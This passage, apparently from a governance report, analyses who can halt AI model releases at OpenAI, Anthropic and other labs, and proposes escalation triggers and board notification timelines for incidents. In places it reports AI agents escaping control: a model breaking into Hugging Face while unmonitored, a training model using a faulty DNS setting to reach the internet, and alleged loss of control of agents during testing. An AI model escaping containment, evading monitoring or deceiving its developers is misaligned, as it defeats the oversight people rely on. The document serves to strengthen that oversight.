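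California's Attorney General sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group over the attack in November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes protections from models while it trains and experiments with them. It also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state still has to prove these claims, and an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. But if even part of the complaint is right, a committee with authority only over releases would miss much of the danger.

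Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to models the company uses internally, while its newer Frontier Governance Framework largely covers external deployment. OpenAI wrote the newer framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU code, so that framework is the one that exposes the company to penalties under SB 53. The campaign also found that the Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, did not mention the Safety and Security Committee's power to stop a deployment, so an employee who relied on it would not learn of that power.

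### Who defines "safety and security"

Both the mission-only rule and the approval right depend on the phrase "safety and security", which the memorandum does not define. Releasing a model that can find unknown flaws in software is an easy case, but other decisions are harder to classify. Not For Private Gain asked whether the SSC had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which one person might call a safety decision and another an ordinary sale. It is also unclear whether the phrase covers a cut to the monitoring budget or a launch by a partner that OpenAI does not control.

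If the mandate does not name someone to settle such cases, management will usually settle them first by deciding what to put on the committee's agenda. Paragraph 13 of the memorandum avoids this problem for resources by giving the Foundation's board the final decision, but paragraph 9 has no equivalent provision for the scope of the approval right.

The answer may be in two documents that OpenAI has not published. One is the written consent of 15 September 2024, in which the board set out the SSC's authority. Only the phrase quoted in the memorandum is public. The other is the contract that creates the approval right. OpenAI must promptly give the Attorney General that contract and any material amendments, so the state should be able to check its terms. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain wrote that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the contract, including whether it was still in place.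 The campaign presumed that OpenAI was complying, and no public evidence shows otherwise.

OpenAI could publish the list of decisions that need the committee's consent on its own. A company may have good reasons to keep its security procedures confidential, but there seems to be less reason to keep this list secret.

### Who sits on the committee

The Foundation and OpenAI Group have mostly the same directors. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight Foundation directors, and all except Kolter also serve on OpenAI Group's board. In July 2026 David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards. Both run companies that are OpenAI customers, which Not For Private Gain considers a possible conflict of interest.

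OpenAI argues that the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". Directors who serve on both boards know the business, and they are unlikely to have one board undo the other's work. But the overlap also means that the Foundation's directors are largely supervising themselves. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman of the SSC also sit on the company's board, so until September 2026 Kolter was the only one of the committee's four members who did not. The memorandum requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties, but OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer helps provide it.

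Both states required a second Foundation-only director within a year of the restructuring, by late October 2026. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the SSC. The announcement lists him only as a "non-voting observer" at OpenAI Group, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both organisations.

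Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The announcement also describes him as a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. In that job he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years, and called these figures subjective.

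Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's condition as the Delaware Department of Justice worded it, which required at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, to have no seat on the company's board. California's wording is less clear, because paragraph 14 calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano counts if "current" means a director at the deadline, but not if it means a director in October 2025, in which case an existing director had to give up a seat on the company's board. OpenAI seems to have read it the second way at first, since it wrote that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone.

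The second reading is reasonable and serves the clause's main purpose, but if an existing director had moved instead, one fewer person would serve on both boards. Christiano's arrival leaves that number unchanged, at nine of the Foundation's eleven directors if nobody else has left. Three of the SSC's five members would still hold seats on the board of the company they oversee.

### Clauses a mandate needs

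The gaps in OpenAI's public terms suggest what a drafter should settle in advance:

1. Scope. Define safety and security, give examples of hard cases, and let the committee decide whether a doubtful case falls within its mandate.
2. Stages. Name training, internal deployment, release and continued use after release, and state which powers apply to each.
3. Consent. List the actions that need the committee's approval beforehand, and provide that silence is not approval.
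4. Orders. Allow the committee to require repairs, restrictions, delays, halts and withdrawals, using the word "require" and not "request".
5. Grounds for decisions. State which interests members may weigh, and whether they may depart from the safety framework in both directions or only to be stricter.
6. Membership. Exclude executives, and require a majority of members, not just the chair, to have no seat on the board of the company they oversee. Specify who can remove them.
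7. Information. Give every member direct access to staff and test results, whether or not management has shown them to the board.
8. Resources. Give the committee its own budget and the right to hire experts without management's permission.
9. Urgent decisions. Say how many members can act between meetings, and let them impose a temporary halt until the rest can meet.
10. Legal force. If the committee belongs to a parent organisation, bind the operating company by contract or in its charter, and state what follows if management proceeds without consent.
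11. Changes. Require a fixed period of notice, and preferably an outsider's consent, before anyone reduces the committee's powers.
12. Publication. Publish the mandate and any contract that gives it force, leaving out only details that would endanger security.

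## Where other developers place the authority

At Anthropic, the chief executive and one designated staff member normally decide whether to release a model, and they tell the board afterwards. The company's main safeguard against a bad decision is a group of outside trustees who choose most of the directors. Google, Meta and Microsoft have mostly left release decisions to internal councils and executives.

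### Anthropic's ordinary procedure

The rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. They centre on the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In it the company assesses how dangerous its models are and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Each report goes through four steps:

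1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff look for weaknesses in it, and trusted outsiders usually comment too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report. They also make the "ultimate determination" on any plans to develop or deploy models that follow from it.
4. They promptly send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the outside trustees) the report, their decisions and the staff's comments.

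The officer's approval covers decisions about developing models as well as deploying them, so it can apply to a training run. The policy doesn't specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. If both must approve, as the wording suggests, the officer can block a release that the chief executive wants. But the policy doesn't protect the officer from being dismissed for doing so.

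Anthropic's directors can still intervene, because a board can give management orders at any time. But Anthropic's management, unlike OpenAI's under its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), does not ordinarily have to wait for the directors' consent.

The one exception involves what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that a developer's dangerous model adds little risk because competitors' models already pose much the same danger. If this argument plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. A veto is sensible here because the argument suits a company that wants to proceed and is hard for outsiders to check. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and so would normally decide whether the argument played a major role or a lesser one. If the role was lesser, the company only has to explain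 more of its reasoning, such as how its safeguards compare with its competitors'.

The board and the Trust also approve Risk Reports rather than model releases, and Anthropic doesn't produce a Risk Report for every new model. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis, but the policy does not require the board to approve that analysis.

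Anthropic's rules for internal deployment apply mostly after its staff have started using a model. Once the company determines that such a model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, from sabotage by the model or from automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report must review how the company decided to use such models and whether those decisions still seem reasonable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on a review process before internal deployment, so there is some earlier check, but the policy gives the board no part in it.

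The policy does entitle the board to a fair amount of information:

- every Risk Report, with the decisions management took and the staff's comments;
- a quarterly update on staff reports of possible breaches of the policy, including those that turned out to be unfounded;
- prompt notice of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk;
- the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals for improving safeguards.

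At least 200 employees must also receive the unredacted Risk Report. This should make it harder for management to give the directors a softened version, because many people could spot the difference.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives approval power to the full board and does not mention the committee, so under the policy the committee has no veto like the SSC's.

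### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh safety against profit but doesn't ensure that they will. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the company wanted a legal structure that would commit it to safety and still allow investors to make money. It decided to let people with no financial interest in the company choose most of the board.

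Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health.

The Trust's power comes from a special Class T share, which carries no right to profits and no vote on ordinary shareholder business. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of its public share offering, states that this share generally lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the board's authorised members. Anthropic phased in this power over time and as it raised more money.

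"Authorised" matters because a seat can be empty. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, set out who had chosen each director in early October, before the share offering:

| Who elects them | Seats | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| The Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |
| Holders of common shares | 2 | Dario Amodei (chief executive), Daniela Amodei (president) |
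| Holders of voting preferred shares | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |

With one seat vacant, the Trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so his side would have won if the board had split evenly over a release. The Trust could fix this by filling the seat, and Anthropic may have changed the rule on ties when it prepared to sell shares. Still, anyone assessing the arrangement should count only the directors in office.

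The Trust also has some powers under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic must brief it regularly on model training, test results, safeguards and risks. The trustees can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and they must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. They see the report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic may not stop them from publishing criticism as long as they leave out confidential details.

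But the Trust can't order a halt, and its consent to a decision matters only where marginal risk plays a major role. It also can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The board must approve any change to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy but only has to consult the Trust.

The Trust is better placed to deal with a board that has neglected safety for a year than with a release planned for next week. If the trustees learned that management had approved a model they considered too dangerous, they could advise against releasing it. They could also request an outside review, but Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, and the policy doesn't require the release to wait for their comments. If the directors refused to act, the trustees could replace the ones they had elected, and the new majority could order a halt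 or dismiss the chief executive. That threat might persuade the existing directors to intervene. If it didn't, the model could easily be in public use before the new directors first met.

### The founders' votes

Separately from the Trust, Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. In board elections, they can use these votes only for the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. All other voting shareholders together have 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so public investors can't use their votes to force the company to release models faster.

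It is harder to tell whether anyone can override the Trust. loops found nothing in the company's pre-offering charter that let other shareholders do so. Converting the Trust's share into an ordinary one required the Trust's consent. loops presumed that the trust agreement, which was not public, contained some way of dissolving the Trust. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the later filing that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. The filing creates a class of employee shares that carry votes on "certain limited matters", which fits his reading.

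Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. If he is right, the Trust protects the company's safety commitments from outside investors better than from the people who run the company. The founders may have intended this, since they regard themselves as stewards of the mission, but a chief executive who is sincere about safety can still misjudge a model.

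The board's leadership raises a similar concern. Daniela Amodei chairs the board, is the company's president and is the chief executive's sister. Nasdaq treats the Trust as a controlling owner because it controls the board, and therefore exempts Anthropic from having an independent nominating and governance committee, a requirement meant to limit executives' influence. The Standard reports that the company has used the exemption to put her on that committee.

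### The end of the unconditional pledge to pause

Anthropic's policy used to contain a simpler promise that didn't depend on what competitors did. In a summary of the October 2024 version, the company described a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The promise still left some room for judgement. Under the May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if a model needed stronger safeguards that the company couldn't put in place immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

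Version 3.0 replaced this promise on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends, for example, that developers of models able to automate AI research have a strong argument that even well-resourced states could not steal and misuse them. Anthropic no longer commits to meeting such standards on its own.

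What remains is a set of conditional promises. Two of them can require a delay:

- Anthropic is ahead: if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
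- Competitors are careful: if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for its safety, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

A third promise, to try to match a competitor's better safeguard if it costs no more to adopt, does not necessarily involve a delay.

These conditions do not cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic would have no duty to delay in that situation. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

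"Highly capable" here means that either the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress has doubled or Anthropic expects it to. The doubling is measured against both the rate Anthropic would otherwise predict and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. This second test also requires that automated research plausibly explains much of the doubling. A steady or slowing pace does not pass, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. Management makes the initial judgement, and Anthropic may already have made it. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of other publications, reports that by 10 November the company had changed its share filing from "may imminently meet" the threshold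 to "has met" it. If this second-hand report is correct, the first promise now depends mainly on how far ahead Anthropic believes it is.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that one company's restraint may not make the world safer. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company had hoped that its original policy would lead to common standards or laws. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* quotes Anthropic's assessment that some parts of this plan worked "as we hoped, but others have not". Anthropic also found a fixed list of safeguards for future models too rigid.

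In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accepts that it was better for Anthropic to admit the change than to break its promise quietly. But he argues that people had relied on the promise, and that withdrawing it makes it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other's commitments. He calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. He also cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks that if Anthropic didn't meet its own recommended standards even while it was in the lead, it would be a sign that voluntary self-regulation has largely failed.

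Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable, but every developer can make it at the same time. Each can cite the others as its reason not to stop, which leads to the race they all say they want to avoid. An unconditional promise was valuable partly because it removed that excuse. But a promise the company would have abandoned under pressure wasn't worth much. According to the policy, the situation Anthropic feared had not yet arisen when it made the change.

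For oversight, the main effect is on what directors can hold management to. Under the old policy, a director could ask whether the required safeguards were in place and object if they weren't. Now the director has to judge whether an argument for going ahead is convincing, which takes more expertise and makes it easier for management to prevail. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies an offsetting benefit, which is that Risk Reports let the company warn that the danger from the industry as a whole is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. Such a warning would at least alert the directors to the danger.

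Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, according to its update log (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Trust its regular briefings and its powers over outside reviews. Version 3.3 mainly revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, in July, narrowed the group entitled to see unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

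On 30 November, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But when management is free to begin a pause, it can usually end it too. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

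### Councils and executives at Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The frameworks that Google, Meta and Microsoft published in 2025 assign release decisions to managers. Companies revise these documents often, so newer versions may exist.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relied on internal bodies, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, to review the response plan when a model approached a dangerous level of capability. The model could be generally released only after the appropriate body accepted its safety case, a structured argument that the model's risks are acceptable. In September 2025 Google extended these reviews to some large internal deployments.

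Meta's Frontier AI Framework gave the decision to senior leaders. Meta would not release a model that reached the "high" risk level until the company had reduced the risk, and it would stop developing a model that reached the "critical" level. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework left the final decision to the executives responsible for AI governance or their delegates. xAI's framework made individual staff members responsible for particular risks but was less clear about who would make the final decision on release.

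A council can be strict. Its members may know the models far better than any outside director, and they can get involved while engineers can still change the design. But they work for the chief executive, who can overrule them, reorganise the council or choose more agreeable members.

The parent company's directors could correct this, but they oversee much larger businesses and must divide their time between AI model safety, advertising, cloud computing and many other matters. An audit committee could take on model safety, but Boeing's audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks before the 737 MAX crashes. A company that relies on such a committee should write model safety into the committee's charter and specify which council decisions must reach it.

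Some of these companies made promises in the EU's code of practice and the White House accord, but neither document legally obliges them to give a board committee a veto over releases.

### How the arrangements compare

A committee with a veto is the best of these arrangements for stopping a particular release, because it can act on one decision without replacing anybody. It needs timely information and members willing to confront management. OpenAI's committee may be less willing to confront management because its membership overlaps with the company's board.

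The Trust is further removed from commercial pressure because its trustees have no financial stake and don't owe their positions to shareholders. It can influence every decision the board makes, including who runs the company, but it has to work through other people, who may not act in time.

Management councils are the quickest and best informed, and any developer needs something like them. But unless a board receives their findings and can enforce them, they provide expert advice more than independent control.

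A developer could combine all three. Anthropic, for example, could keep the Trust and give the board's safety and risk committee an approval right over critical deployments. The trustees would then choose the people who hold the veto, and nobody would have to replace the board to stop a release.

Outside enforcement is weak almost everywhere. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it, but Anthropic handles its legal obligations in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A breach of the policy would therefore break the law only if the separate framework contained the same rule. Anthropic promises that about once a year an outside firm will review whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

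Selling shares to the public gives investors somewhat more leverage. Before the sale, they need a 2% stake to sue over neglect of the public benefit, which is about $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that The Standard reported. Afterward, they need a stake of only $2 million.

| Who decides | Independent of management? | What they can halt | The board's part | Who outside can enforce it |
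|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the SSC | Partly: no executives, but three of five members are also company directors | Releases; probably training and internal deployment | A committee of the Foundation's board holds the approval right | California's Attorney General, under the 2025 memorandum |
| Anthropic, normally: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No | Releases, training and internal deployment | Management informs it afterwards | Nobody under the policy itself; California's Attorney General if its SB 53 framework has the same rule |
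| Anthropic, where marginal risk plays a major role: the same two, plus the board and the Trust | The Trust is; the board includes executives | Plans that depend on the Risk Report | It must approve the report, as must the Trust | As above |
| Google, Meta and Microsoft, under their 2025 frameworks: internal councils or executives | No | Releases; in some cases development or internal deployment | The frameworks did not require its approval | California's Attorney General, where an SB 53 framework includes the rule |

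## Setting the triggers for escalation

A committee can use its veto only on decisions that reach it. The people who run a model usually notice a problem first, but they may have a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it could stop their own work. OpenAI tightened its security rules for training in August 2026. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said people were "unable to proceed with their workloads" until a training run met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

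A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that makes escalation compulsory. Without one, an engineer who sees a strange result has to decide on the spot whether it is serious enough to report to directors. The engineer may stay quiet because the result is probably harmless and reporting it will annoy colleagues who have a deadline, and the same reasoning applies to each later result. A rule written months earlier, before anyone knew whose project it would delay, removes that decision. It also protects the person who reports and lets someone check later whether a warning reached the right people.

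Fixed triggers can miss dangers nobody foresaw, and staff may treat anything that doesn't meet them as safe. OpenAI had the first problem when its new models outgrew its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates to December 2023, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Triggers should therefore be a minimum, and any employee should be free to escalate a concern that meets none of them.

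Triggers work best when they rest on facts that staff can check quickly, as in OpenAI's new monitoring rule. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and tests in which models use tools, for all models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

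This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, but Help Net Security's account mentions no point at which directors would hear about a pause. A board needs its own separate triggers for plans and accidents.

### Triggers for deployments

The most obvious trigger is a model reaching a capability threshold in the safety framework. But tests can understate what a model can do, so waiting for proof may delay escalation too long. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". In its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company wrote that it had sometimes treated models as past a threshold because it could not rule out that they were.

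OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the critical level of cyber capability, which covers models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The company paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

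"Not ruled out" is therefore a better trigger than "reached", but it needs a limit, because nobody can rule anything out with certainty. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, scores chosen beforehand to suggest that a model may have reached a dangerous level. A mandate could use these to help set the limit, by requiring management to tell the committee whenever a model passes one, before anyone argues about what the score means.

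Weakened safeguards should also trigger escalation. The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. None of these conditions involves the directors, whereas Anthropic's board has to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on a similar argument. Smaller reductions are easier to miss. Monitoring that adds a fifth to computing costs is an obvious place to save money, so the committee should hear about any cut to a safeguard it relied on when it allowed a release.

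An existing model can become more dangerous when it is given new access or autonomy. The Preparedness Framework requires a fresh review after a "significant change in the deployment conditions" that makes the earlier reports inapplicable. Its examples include letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) and releasing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. People can disagree about what counts as "significant", so the trigger would be easier to apply if it listed specific permissions, such as live internet access, spending money, or changing the company's own code without human approval.

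Triggers based on releases miss large training runs, which have no launch date or customers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to unreleased models in some cases, for example if the company's forecasts suggest that one could pose a severe risk during development, but boards need a more definite trigger. The 10^26 computing operations that define a frontier model in California's SB 53 would be a poor choice, because all of a leading developer's main training runs would exceed that figure. A developer could instead notify the committee of any run that will use more computing power than its largest so far, or that it expects to produce a model past a threshold. In August, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller runs tested its safeguards. A committee with this trigger would have been told about the large run at the planning stage.

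Disagreement among the safety reviewers is the easiest trigger to apply. At OpenAI, the chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes any final decisions the group needs, so a recommendation that looks unanimous could hide a split. A mandate could require that the committee receive every written dissent on a critical deployment and every case in which management rejects the reviewers' advice. A habitual objector might overuse this, but directors can read a one-page dissent in a few minutes. The more serious risk is that reviewers who work for the chief executive will stop putting their doubts in writing. Letting them send dissents directly to the committee's chair would help a little.

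### Triggers for incidents

Incident triggers should depend on what happened, because staff rarely know in the first hours how much harm it caused. Five conditions cover most of what a board needs to hear:

- Effects outside the company: a model reaches a system, account or person that nobody authorised it to reach, whether or not anyone can show damage.
- Loss of containment: a model gets past a barrier meant to isolate it, even if it does nothing afterwards.
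- Repetition of a known fault: a problem returns after management has reported it fixed.
- A missing monitor: staff find that a model above a set level of capability has been running without the monitoring it should have had.
- A possible legal duty to report: someone thinks the law may require the company to notify a public authority.

A lapse in monitoring deserves the committee's attention even if nothing else went wrong, because the lack of alerts then looks like good news. Monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face in July. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained this by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had in effect decided that the model didn't need monitoring, based on a guess that monitoring could have corrected.

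Repetition matters because even a fault that may be minor shows, when it returns, that the repair failed. With a repetition trigger, for example, Boeing's directors would have been asked whether to accept another repair plan for the wrongly certified manufacturing steps, a question that a progress report does not raise. The trigger only works if someone keeps a list of past faults and checks new ones against it.

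Technical staff can now learn of some incidents within minutes. In September a model that OpenAI was training used a faulty setting in DNS, the internet's address system, to get online. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When detection is that fast, most of the delay in informing a board comes from people deciding whether to tell it.

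### The path in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The April 2025 text sets out how a finding moves through OpenAI:

1. Staff run automated tests on every covered model and send the results to the SAG in a Capabilities Report.
2. The SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper testing.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more tests of the protections, or recommend stronger ones.
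4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains.
5. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "can review decisions" and require reports from management. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

The SAG must review every deployment the framework covers, and it decides whether a deployment is covered when that is unclear. Nothing in the framework triggers the fifth step. OpenAI promises the SSC "visibility into processes", but sets no condition under which management must bring it a decision and no deadline for doing so. The framework also doesn't require the SSC to ask for anything.

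Management also has considerable control over the earlier steps. It appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The SAG has committed to keeping its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Management can also decide without the SAG, which has no power to "filibuster". That makes sense in an emergency, when waiting for a meeting could be dangerous, but the framework doesn't require management to tell the SSC when it has bypassed the SAG. The fast track for urgent risks runs from the SAG's chair to management and also leaves out the SSC.

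Coggins and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, examined the same text by separating what a safety policy permits from what it claims. They concluded that reducing AI risks takes stronger governance than the industry's current self-regulation. The framework's wording on escalation to directors supports them, because it doesn't require management to bring particular decisions to the SSC, although the unpublished contract behind the SSC's approval right may well do so.

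The 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* does not fill the gap. For deployment decisions, OpenAI refers readers back to the 2025 text. For accidents, it has a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan, under which staff assess an incident's severity and notify "appropriate internal teams". The framework's summary of that plan mentions no directors, although the plan itself may. The framework mentions the SSC only where OpenAI promises to present the committee with material changes to the framework. For European purposes, the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, are responsible for overseeing systemic risk. A serious incident could therefore concern two boards, and the framework doesn't explain which would be told first.

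OpenAI was still revising its rules in the autumn. On 29 September it proposed an alert system that would contact a person on call and automatically pause the affected training run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It was also working on a framework to codify this and other practices. An AI-generated summary on an OECD website, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team and given its duties to other groups. If so, some of the people who applied the old triggers changed jobs while the company was rewriting them. Each trigger should belong to a named post with a deputy, so that a reorganisation can't leave it without an owner.

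### What "may be reviewed" leaves open

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI described how it decides whether its protections are sufficient at each of its three stages. It wrote that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC.

For the SAG, this is weaker than the 2025 text, under which the group had to review every covered deployment. For the SSC, whose review was already optional, little has changed. "May" leaves several things open:

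- whether anyone has to send a particular determination to either body;
- who chooses which ones to send;
- whether the review comes before the model advances or afterwards;
- whether the SSC's oversight includes the power to refuse consent.

On a charitable reading, "may" could reflect that the statement covers many small decisions during research that neither body needs to see. OpenAI also wrote that a model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, though it didn't name the reviewer. A public statement doesn't by itself amend the framework, so the SAG's older duties presumably continue.

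If the people who make a determination also choose whether to send it up for review, they can avoid review when they most need it. OpenAI could fix this with one sentence: "Staff must send the SSC every determination that meets a listed trigger, and the model may not advance until the SSC has answered."

### Legal deadlines and the board's last useful hour

Some incidents also start a legal clock. In California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is any of the following:

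- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, such as a model's cyberattack causing over $1 billion in damage, leads to actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

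The legal definition of a reportable incident is narrow. If a model broke into another company's systems but injured no one and did modest damage, the developer might have nothing to report unless the model had also deceived it. A board that asked to hear only about legally reportable incidents would miss a lot.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shares some key definitions with California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California has the same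 24-hour rule.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary EU code of practice sets deadlines for these reports based on the kind of harm.

Directors can have a say only if they hear early enough to act before the report goes out. If they need 8 hours to assemble, hear the facts and decide, and staff then need 4 hours to finish and send the report, directors must hear at least 12 hours before the deadline. The 8-hour and 4-hour figures are assumptions, and a company should replace them with times from its own drills.

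| Rule | Kind of incident | Deadline | When the clock starts | Latest hour for the board to hear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers that the incident poses this risk | 12 |
| California, SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | 348 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the incident | 12 |
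| New York, RAISE Act | Any other critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, according to a description from December 2025 | 60 |
| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 36 |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above | 108 |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days | As above | 228 |
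| EU code | Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | As above | 348 |

In the first hours nobody may know which row applies, and one incident can fall under several. It is safest to apply the shortest deadline to any incident that might be reportable, so the board must hear of it by hour 12.

Even that may overstate the time available, because SB 53 doesn't define "discovering". If the clock starts when an engineer recognises the danger, and the engineer takes ten hours to tell a manager, the manager has two hours left to reach the directors.

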